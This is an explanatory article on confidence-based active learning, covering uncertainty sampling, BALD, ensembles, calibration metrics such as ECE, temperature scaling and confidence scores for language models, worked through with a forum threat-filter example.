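# Confidence-based active learning with a human in the loop

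## How a model comes to choose what people label

In active learning, a machine-learning model in training uses a fixed rule to choose which samples people label next. This suits problems where raw data are plentiful but human judgement is scarce. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the underlying hypothesis that a learning algorithm will do better with less training if it can choose its own data. The most common rules pick the samples the model is least confident about, and the people who label them are the "human in the loop".

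### Labels and their price

Most of this work concerns classification, which means sorting samples into a fixed set of classes, such as whether an email is spam or whether a forum comment threatens someone. A label is the class that a person, the annotator, assigns to one sample. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The goal is for the classifier to sort new samples correctly too.

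Some labels are free, such as those people supply when they mark junk mail in their own inbox. Others are very slow to make. Settles cites an estimate that labelling speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and labelling each separate speech sound 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Marking the genes and diseases in biomedical papers often requires a biologist with a doctorate.

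Large language models had not ended the shortage of labelled data by the start of 2025, when Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that it was still a limiting factor. Only 30% thought AI-generated training data was a workable substitute in their own tasks, though that figure may well be out of date.

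### One round of the loop

Take a forum that wants a filter for threats and has a million old comments on file. Those comments are the pool, the collection of unlabelled samples from which the model chooses. It cannot choose anything until it has had some training, so someone first labels a handful of comments, preferably with a few real threats among them. That handful is the seed set. A round then goes like this:

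1. Train a classifier on every label collected so far.
2. Run it over the pool, so that each comment gets a probability of being a threat.
3. Rank the comments by a query rule, the formula that decides which ones most deserve a label, and take the top few. (Papers often call this formula an acquisition function.)
4. Show those comments to annotators and record their answers.
5. Move the newly labelled comments from the pool to the training set, and go back to step 1.

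The loop has no built-in stopping point. Romberg and colleagues collected details of 33 projects since 2020 that used human annotators. In 39% of them the work stopped when the budget ran out, and in 30% after a check of the model against a separate set of trusted labels.

Settles uses a toy problem to show why labeling the most uncertain points can beat labeling random ones. A classifier has to draw a straight line between two clouds of points, 400 in all. It got 70% of the remaining points right with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 chosen for uncertainty. Most random points lie well inside one cloud, where almost any sensible line would classify them correctly, so their labels add little. The points near the border determine where the line should go. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on a real task, sorting newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey, where choosing for uncertainty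 got 81% right and random choice got 73%. Both tasks are favorable cases, with two classes of equal size.

In stream-based active learning, samples arrive one at a time instead of sitting in a pool, and the program must query or discard each one immediately. This suits devices with little memory. A program can also generate its own samples. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, and that many of the generated images were unrecognisable hybrids of several symbols. Real samples from a pool make sense to the person labelling them.

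### From raw scores to confidence

The second step of the loop needs a probability for each sample. A typical neural classifier first produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, so that the results add up to one:

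$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. If a comment scores 2 for "harmless", 1 for "insult" and 0 for "threat", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities, in this case 67%. With only two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50%, and the least confident samples are those with probabilities nearest 50%.

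The 67% comes only from this arithmetic, so it need not match how often the model is right. Tripling all three scores keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 95%. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide of the programming library scikit-learn, explains that when a well-calibrated two-class model gives samples a probability near 0.8 of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do. Many models are not well calibrated. For example, naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every clue as independent of the others, tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1 when the clues overlap.

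### Where the method came from

Uncertainty sampling is any query rule that selects the samples the model is least sure of. The name comes from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted classifiers for rare topics. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the topic and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. An older technique, relevance feedback, had people label the texts most likely to belong to the topic. This finds examples, but it works less well as the classifier improves and tends to pick redundant ones. Lewis and Gale instead chose the texts whose estimated probability of belonging was closest to 0.5.

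They tried this on titles from the Associated Press newswire, using ten topics, the most common of which made up half a percent of the titles. Each run began with 3 known examples and went through 249 rounds of 4 titles each. For nine of the ten topics, the resulting 999 labels produced a much better classifier than 999 labels chosen by relevance. For six topics, that classifier beat one trained on all 319,463 titles. Classifiers were scored from 0 to 1, combining the share of true members found with the share of flagged titles that were right. On stories about Burma, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.20 for relevance and 0.46 for the full set. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

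Lewis and Gale gave most of the reasons to treat the 500-fold figure with caution. Their classifier got worse with 300 times more data, which means it used the data poorly, and they suspected its method of selecting words. Results also varied between runs, because three unrepresentative starting examples could delay the discovery of others. No annotator took part. The program looked up each answer in the agency's keywords, using a crude match that put the obituary of James Bond, an ornithologist, under "bonds".

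Lewis and Gale also had to correct their classifier's probabilities. It combined the evidence from separate words as if the words were independent, which produces systematically inaccurate estimates, so they added a further statistical step to correct them. Twelve years later, Li and Sethi (2006), in *Confidence-Based Active Learning*, made a correction of this kind central to their method. They measure doubt by the conditional error, which is the chance that the classifier's decision about a given sample is wrong. Some classifiers do not supply this directly. A support vector machine, for instance, gives a score that reflects how far a sample lies from the border between two classes, which is not a probability. Li and Sethi grouped the scores into bins whose widths adapt to the data, and used the bins to estimate the chance of error for each score. People then label only the samples whose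 estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold that the user has set.

Lewis and Gale's ranking rule took four titles in every round, however sure the classifier had become, whereas a threshold on estimated error of, say, 20% produces many questions while the model is poor and few once it is good. A threshold depends more on calibration than a ranking does, because the estimated errors must be accurate and not only in the right order. If the estimated error for a group of samples is 10% but the true error is 30%, a 20% threshold sends none of them to the annotators. Li and Sethi reported good performance on synthetic and real data but acknowledged that they could not guarantee the best possible choice of samples.

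More elaborate query rules have appeared since, but uncertainty sampling was still the most common choice in the 33 projects that Romberg and colleagues examined. Respondents for 28 of those projects said they would use active learning again. This is encouraging, but the survey team found respondents partly by writing to 601 people who had published papers on active learning, and they are unlikely to be neutral about it.

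### Labels for training and decisions in use

Low confidence can also send a case to a person after training, when the model is in use. In this practice, called deferral, the person decides the case instead of the model. *ASPEST* (2023), which combines deferral with active learning, distinguishes them by purpose: deferral keeps the accuracy of decisions at a target, while active learning improves the model for later rounds. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) distinguishes them by what researchers measure. Research on deferral counts the errors made in use plus a penalty for each human intervention, while research on active learning mostly counts labels and the final error rate, and ignores the mistakes a model makes while it is still learning.

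On the forum, a comment with a 55% probability of being a threat could be deferred to a moderator or labeled for training. If the filter defers it, a moderator rules on that comment and the model doesn't change. If it goes into the training set, its label affects how the filter treats every later comment, though the comment itself may be years old and its own fate may no longer matter. The best comments for deferral and for training can also differ. A comment so ambiguous that experienced moderators disagree about it is a good one to defer, because someone ought to take responsibility for the decision, but one more label on it teaches the model little. A forum can also do both by using the moderators' rulings as training labels. The filter then learns on live comments, and the mistakes it makes while learning affect real users.

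### Why the choice matters for safety

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a loop at Google for training language models to recognise ads that break the company's policies. A language model labels a large set of ads, and a program clusters the ads under each label. Where clusters with different labels overlap, experts judge pairs of ads that lie close together but carry opposite labels. The loop uses no confidence score. Training on about 250 to 450 such examples replaced training on 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. On the easier of two tasks, the larger model's agreement with the experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 (on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), while the smaller model's rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The experts were also better annotators than the crowdworkers, so it is unclear how much of the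 gain came from choosing the examples well and how much from labelling them well.

The model's choice determines which examples people spend their limited time judging. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so experts who read ads at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

Confidence-based selection also relies on the model's own signal of where it might be wrong because, as Lewis and Gale pointed out, unlabelled data offer no other guide. People are therefore not asked to label the examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Google's method can similarly miss a whole family of bad ads that the first model labels harmless, because those ads may form no conflicting pairs. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) add in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* that the uncertainty estimates of deep neural networks are usually uncalibrated,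 which can lead to poor selection and a model that is less accurate on new data and badly calibrated.

Finally, choosing examples this way changes the data people use to estimate error rates. Krause and Chang split the experts' labels at random between training and testing, so the test ads were borderline cases too. About 40% of the chosen ads were violations, compared with roughly 5% in the crowdworkers' sets. A score on such a test measures how well the model performs on hard cases, but doesn't directly estimate how often the filter errs in ordinary use. Lewis and Gale had already warned that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a nonrandom sample would require new methods.

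## Getting a confidence score from a model

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation is the highest softmax probability, because a classifier already computes it for every sample it classifies. Ranking the forum's million comments this way takes one pass over the pool. Poor calibration spoils the ranking, though. When Bui and colleagues randomly rescaled the raw scores of a classifier for handwritten digits, selection by least confidence gave lower accuracy. Even an accurate probability measures the amount of doubt without identifying its source.

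### Two causes of doubt

Suppose the forum's filter gives two comments a 50% probability of being threats. One is "I'm going to kill you", posted by someone who has just lost a game to a friend, and experienced moderators would split evenly on whether it is a threat. The other is a threat in slang missing from the training set, and any moderator who knows the slang would recognise it. The uncertainty about the first comment is label ambiguity (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however many labels people add. The uncertainty about the second is model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which more labels could remove. Labelling the slang comment is far more likely to be worth the annotator's time, but both comments have the same top probability.

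Training several models on the same labels can help show whether a message is ambiguous or just unfamiliar to the models. If the training set has many similar jokes with conflicting labels, every model should learn to give a joke of that kind about a 50% chance of being a threat. If a message uses slang that the training set doesn't explain, the models will interpret it differently, and some may give it a 99% chance of being a threat while others give it 1%.

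### Ensembles and query by committee

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained five copies of a neural network on all the data, each with different random starting values and the examples in a different order, and then averaged the five sets of probabilities. They also tried training each copy on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. This is common practice with simpler models, but it made the results worse.

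Averaging also makes the answers more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first four extra networks. But five networks need five times the memory of one and five times the computing to train and run, and active learning repeats the training with every batch of labels.

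In query by committee, each member of an ensemble votes for a class, and people label the samples with the most divided votes. With five members, a three-to-two split indicates more doubt than a unanimous vote. Counting votes ignores each member's confidence, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead measured how far each member's probabilities were from the ensemble's average.

Disagreement within a committee cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then gave it letters, which it could not classify correctly. The members disagreed more about letters that look unlike any digit and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Selecting examples by disagreement would therefore leave the letter I out of the annotators' queue.

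### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one part. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. It runs the same sample through the network many times, with a different random part off each time, and treats the runs as members of an ensemble. This requires training and storing only one network, but each sample in the pool needs many runs.

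The dropout runs all share one set of learned weights, so they vary less than separately trained networks do. In the experiment with letters, dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The separately trained ensemble did this much less often, and its uncertainty about the letters rose faster as networks were added.

### BALD

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) is a query rule that tries to score model uncertainty alone. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). In Bayesian statistics, training produces a range of plausible parameter settings for a model instead of a single best one. In practice, ensemble members or dropout runs approximate that range.

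BALD measures doubt by entropy. For a set of probabilities $p_k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. For an ensemble of $M$ members, where $p^{(m)}$ is the set of probabilities from member $m$, the BALD score is

$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

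The first term is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty. The second term is the average of the members' individual entropies, which estimates label ambiguity. The difference estimates model uncertainty, the part of the total that comes from disagreement between members.

| Members' probabilities of a threat | Top probability after averaging | Total doubt (bits) | Average doubt of members | BALD score |
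|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| All 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The joke belongs in the row where all members give 50%. Each member's entropy equals the ensemble's total of 1 bit, so the score is 0. For the slang, half the members give 99% and half give 1%. The average is again 50% and the total again 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92. The top probability and the total entropy rank the two comments equally, while BALD selects the slang for annotation but not the joke. When all the members give 99%, the score is 0 whether or not they are right.

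Houlsby and colleagues reached the same formula by looking for the sample whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that directly means updating the model once for every possible label of every candidate sample, which is two million updates for a million comments and two classes. But the information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label, so a program can use the current members' predictions and skip the trial updates. Houlsby and colleagues also explained that total entropy alone can fail in classification because it can keep selecting samples near the border between classes or in regions where the labels are noisy.

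In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) combined BALD with dropout runs. On handwritten digits, they started with 20 labelled images and added 10 per round. Reaching a 5% error rate took 835 labels with random selection, 355 with total entropy, 335 with BALD and 295 with choosing the images that had the lowest top probability after averaging the runs. Removing label ambiguity from the score brought no advantage here, perhaps because few handwritten digits are truly ambiguous. Averaging did help, since the same rules gave lower accuracy when applied to a single ordinary run.

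On 900 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous, the top probability was useless because it gave every image in the pool the same score. BALD found more of the cancers than random selection did and improved the classifier faster. After four rounds of 100 images, the classifier was better than one trained on the entire pool. Gal and colleagues suggested that this was because BALD had avoided similar images with contradictory labels. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because each test set had only 200 images and the two sets gave very different results. Each experiment took 20 hours because they retrained the network from its original weights in every round. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that BALD scores one sample at a time, so using it to choose a whole batch ignores overlap between the samples.

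Astronomers used BALD in *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) to choose which galaxy images people should label. They explain a high score as "confident disagreement" between possible models.

### How well the two kinds of doubt come apart

The two numbers that the formula produces may not measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested such formulas on image classifiers and found that the two estimates rose and fell together so closely that they hardly captured separate kinds of doubt. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the rank correlation in that benchmark was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where 1 means that both estimates rank the images in the same order. In its own comparison, the correlation was 0.31 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for one pretrained on other data. This is a problem for BALD, because most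 classifiers today start from a pretrained model. Some of the overlap may be real, since an image that people find ambiguous can also be one that a model has not learned to handle.

There are also objections to the formula itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the criticism that BALD's score is not highest under complete ignorance. In the table above, members spread evenly from 0% to 100% score 0.28, far below the 0.92 of two confident camps, even though an even spread is a natural way to represent having learned nothing. The paper prefers to measure disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities, which it says avoids this problem. In this example, though, variance also ranks the two camps (0.24) above the even spread (0.08).

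A small ensemble also limits the score, and *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies how this limit depends on the number of members and classes. With five members, the BALD score cannot exceed log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, while the total uncertainty over 100 classes can reach 6.6 bits. The limit matters little for a filter with two classes, where neither number can exceed 1 bit. The paper also raises a more serious concern, collapse, in which the estimated model uncertainty shrinks even though the training data are still inadequate.

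*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes BALD for choosing labels that reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, whether or not those parameters matter for the predictions the model will be used to make. If the forum's pool contains old comments in a language that its current users never write, BALD may select them for labeling, because its formula doesn't account for which comments the filter will face.

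People can also resolve some doubt that looks like label ambiguity. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that users of a decision system often have information the model lacks. A filter that reads single comments may stay at 50% on the joke, while a moderator who can see the rest of the thread is sure. More labels on single comments would not help that filter, but giving it the thread might.

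Checking whether a score leads to good active learning may not settle these arguments. Farquhar (2022) warns in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that difficulties unrelated to the quality of the uncertainty estimates can distort this test. Experiments so far support averaging over several models or runs more clearly than subtracting the label ambiguity. Subtraction is most attractive where annotators often disagree, as they do over threats and insults, but *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reports that existing estimates of model uncertainty do little better than chance when ambiguity is substantial.

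### Three scores for language models

Training five copies of a large language model is rarely affordable, so researchers mostly take scores from a single one. Such a model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If a prompt asks it to classify a comment as "threat" or "harmless", the probability of the chosen word can serve as the confidence. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, a common score is the geometric mean:

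$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. The geometric mean adjusts for length, whereas the product shrinks with every extra token, even when the model is confident. This score takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial models do not provide the probabilities. It also depends on wording, because a model may be confident of a fact and still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing it. *I-CALM* (2026) lists the wording, the length and the method of combining tokens among the things that can distort such scores. One way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the same model whether its proposed answer is correct and use the probability of the single word "True", as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does.

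Alternatively, the prompt can ask for a confidence score alongside the answer. This works with any model that produces text. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. One variant therefore asks for probabilities that must add up to one across several candidate answers, including "None of the above". Another infers confidence from hedging words such as "probably". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but attach poorly calibrated probabilities to them.

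The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and take the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If seven answers out of ten match, the confidence is 70%. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls this formula self-consistency. Ten answers cost ten times as much as one. For free text, a program must also determine which answers mean the same thing, usually with a second model that checks whether one statement follows from another. Unlike a committee of separate models, this method draws all its answers from one set of parameters. An even split between "threat" and "harmless" could reflect an ambiguous comment or a gap in the training data.

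### What the comparisons found

Researchers compare these scores on two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC matters most for a query rule that ranks samples. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It matters most for a rule that uses a threshold.

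*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It took three confidence scores from each response: one from the token probabilities, one that the model stated as a number, and one from another language model's rating of the hedging words. Averaged over all the models, the hedging score had the best AUROC and ECE. For a smaller group of models, the study also generated ten more answers per question and measured how often they contradicted the original. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this group, this agreement score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.7 for the other three scores. Its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for token probabilities and more than 0.2 for hedging words and stated numbers.

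The good results for hedging words should be discounted somewhat. The smallest models often ignored the required format, and the rating model gave these garbled responses low confidence. Many of them were wrong, which made the hedging score look better for a reason that had little to do with hedging. The token score may also have been at a disadvantage because it covered the whole response, including the explanation before the answer.

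Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, using four models and 500 questions from each of four datasets. On the three datasets with open answers, the averages for stated confidence were:

| What the prompt asks for | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five responses | ECE, one response | ECE, five responses |
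|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two candidate answers, a number for each | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Numbers over candidates that add up to one | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Hedging words | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Asking for alternatives helped, and asking five times helped more. The best method that used only agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.78, so agreement and stated confidence seem to complement each other. Repetition made results worse in some cases where the model was nearly always right. For example, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the questions in one dataset correctly, and repeating the request for a single number raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.11 because a few stray answers lowered the confidence too much.

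Hedging words ranked last in Wang and Zhang's study and first in the study by Tao and colleagues. To score the hedges, Wang and Zhang gave each expression on a fixed list a set number, whereas Tao and colleagues had another model judge each response as a whole. The studies also used different kinds of question, so neither ranking will necessarily hold for a new task.

Whether token probabilities or stated numbers work better can depend on the text that comes before the answer when the token probability is read. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) varied only this text, using answers from five open models on four datasets. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.57 when read after the bare question, well below the 0.70 of the stated numbers. It rose to 0.76 when read after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking improved in all 20 combinations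 of model and dataset, but calibration did not improve in the same way, and the token score read after the original prompt was overconfident in all 20.

The evidence favors token probabilities more clearly for filters. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared them with stated confidence in classifiers that detect unsafe content and false statements. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of acceptable items, stated confidence caught none of the bad items on several datasets. Stated confidence can also be too coarse for a query rule. If a model outputs 95% for thousands of comments, the rule cannot rank them.

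None of these comparisons includes the strongest current models or measures whether the chosen samples were worth labelling. On this evidence, a forum that uses a language model as its filter should start with the probability of the class word, taken from the same prompt that produced the label. If the provider hides that probability, the best substitute is to ask the model several times for a number for each class, at several times the cost. Wang and Zhang also describe work in which a weaker second model's answer added useful information, which would give some of the benefit of a committee without training one.

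### Long answers

A confidence score for a class label has a clear meaning because the label is either right or wrong. One score is also enough for a short answer, but not for a long answer that is only partly right. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) contrasts "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which has a short answer, with "Who is George Orwell?", which calls for several paragraphs. The dates in those paragraphs may be right while the name of a school is wrong.

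A score of 95% on such a biography could mean either the probability that the whole answer is correct or the share of the answer that is correct, as a passage quoted in *PIE* (2025) points out. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, about 95% of its content should be right, but the chance that it contains no errors is only 36%. The methods for short answers do not solve this. One false date may barely change a geometric mean over hundreds of mostly easy tokens, and two correct biographies may share few sentences.

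Researchers therefore score each claim separately. A program splits the answer into single claims, generates several more answers to the same question, and checks how many of them support each claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, and that this simple check for support worked as well as or better than more complex methods. Another approach turns each claim into short questions, such as "When was Orwell born?", and applies a short-answer score to those. Both approaches multiply the computation needed. For example, checking 20 claims from one biography against five further answers takes 100 comparisons.

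If each claim in a biography has its own confidence score, a fact-checker can check just a doubtful date instead of the whole text. But people also judge long answers on clarity and completeness, which these scores don't measure. A biography of George Orwell could contain only well-supported claims and still omit that he wrote novels.

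## Checking whether the confidence can be trusted

To check a confidence score, someone has to label samples and compare the labels with the model's answers. One comment isn't enough, because even a well-calibrated filter is wrong on about 20% of the comments it classifies with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups comments with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

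### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ labelled samples into $M$ groups that cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 80–90%. For each group $m$, which has $n_m$ samples, they work out the share of right answers, $\text{acc}_m$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}_m$. ECE weights the gap between the two by the size of each group:

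$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose the forum labels 1,000 comments drawn at random, and its two-class filter performs like this:

| Confidence | Comments | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 54% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 60% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 1.0 |
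| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 92% | 5 | 3.0 |

The last column adds up to 7.3 points, an ECE of 0.073. The filter in this example is overconfident in every group, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, which here is 15 points.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If 1% of comments are threats, a filter that calls every comment harmless with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero, but a query rule can't use its scores to rank comments because they are all the same. ECE also takes a lot of labels to measure. In a group of ten comments with 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy, even when the filter is perfectly calibrated.

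### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the comment with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 67% to 51%. A temperature below 1 raises it. The preferred class stays the same in either case, so accuracy does not change. (The "temperature" setting that makes a language model's text more or less varied uses the same formula.)

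A program finds $T$ by searching for the value that minimises the average of $-\log p$ over labelled samples that the model did not train on, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty for giving the correct class a probability of 1% is twice the penalty for giving it 10%. The search takes a fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues tested this one-number correction on image and text classifiers, most of which had an ECE between 4% and 10% beforehand. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correction cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 fitted numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the labels. Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training samples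 correctly, they can still improve their training score by becoming more confident about them. In one run, this last stage of training lowered the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

The CIFAR-100 correction used 5,000 held-out labels, more than many active-learning projects collect. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) warn in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no mistakes on a very small calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of classifying ten out of ten examples correctly. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

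### Which errors change the questions

With two classes, confidence depends only on how far the preferred class's raw score is ahead of the other's. A lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 before temperature scaling and 0.73 after scaling with a temperature of 3. A comment with a smaller lead has lower confidence at any temperature, so scaling never changes the order of the queue. A forum that labels the 100 least confident comments in each round would choose the same comments with or without scaling, even if scaling reduced its ECE from 0.17 to 0.01. A forum that labels everything below 80% confidence does need the correction, because without it the comment with a lead of 3 would be left out.

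Errors that differ from sample to sample are worse, because they change the ranking. Suppose the filter is well calibrated on ordinary comments but triples the lead it should give to comments in unfamiliar slang. An ordinary comment with a lead of 2 gets 88% confidence. A slang comment that should have a lead of 1, or 73% confidence, gets a lead of 3, or 95%. The rule selects the ordinary comment for labeling first, although the slang comment is more than twice as likely to be misclassified. Rescaling every lead by a single temperature cannot reverse that order.

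Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss a filter's overconfidence on one kind of comment when underconfidence on another cancels it out. For example, a filter might assign 80% confidence to a group of comments, half of them ordinary and half slang, and get 95% of the ordinary ones and 65% of the slang right. Its accuracy for the whole group would be 80%, leaving no gap between accuracy and confidence. Checking accuracy separately for slang, each language or each topic would reveal the difference, but only if someone thinks of the right categories.

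With three or more classes, even one shared temperature can reorder the queue. For example, one comment might have probabilities of 55%, 44% and 1% for "harmless", "insult" and "threat", and another 58%, 21% and 21%. The first comment has the lower top probability, so it comes first in the queue. Mattei and Loureiro give a formula by which a temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. The top probabilities become 49% and 45%, and the second comment moves ahead. A higher temperature boosts small probabilities most, so it lowers the top probability more when two other classes have substantial probabilities than when only one does.

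### Asking first where calibration looks worst

Bui and colleagues introduced this kind of sample-by-sample error into a digit classifier by rescaling each image's raw scores by its own random factor. With this error, least confidence had a higher ECE and lower accuracy than their own query rule over 50 rounds of 10 questions on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. Ordinary networks don't make random errors like this, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to them.

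Their rule estimates the calibration error of every sample in the pool and asks about the largest errors first. The true error is unknown without a label, so the estimate relies on labelled samples that received similar probabilities. For a pool sample $x$, with the model's probabilities written as $h(x)$, it is

$$\widehat{CE}(x) = \left\| \frac{\sum_i k(h(x), h(x_i))\, y_i}{\sum_i k(h(x), h(x_i))} - h(x) \right\|_1$$

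Here $y_i$ is the label of sample $x_i$, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The weight $k$ is large when the model gives $x$ and $x_i$ nearly the same probabilities. The fraction is therefore a weighted average of the labels, dominated by samples with similar predictions, and the double bars add up the differences between this average and the model's probabilities over the classes. Suppose the filter gives a comment a 90% chance of being harmless, and 70% of the labelled comments with similar scores were harmless. The estimated error is |0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.4. If two samples have the same estimated error, the one with the less confident prediction goes first. Exact ties should be rare with an estimate like this, but Bui and colleagues got better results with the tie-break than without it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

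They ran the rule on six sets of images with ten random seeds each and kept the training method the same for all the rules in the table. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare. These are the averages after the final round:

| Dataset | ECE: random | ECE: least confidence | ECE: Bui and colleagues | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: least confidence | Accuracy: Bui and colleagues |
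|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 77.9% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
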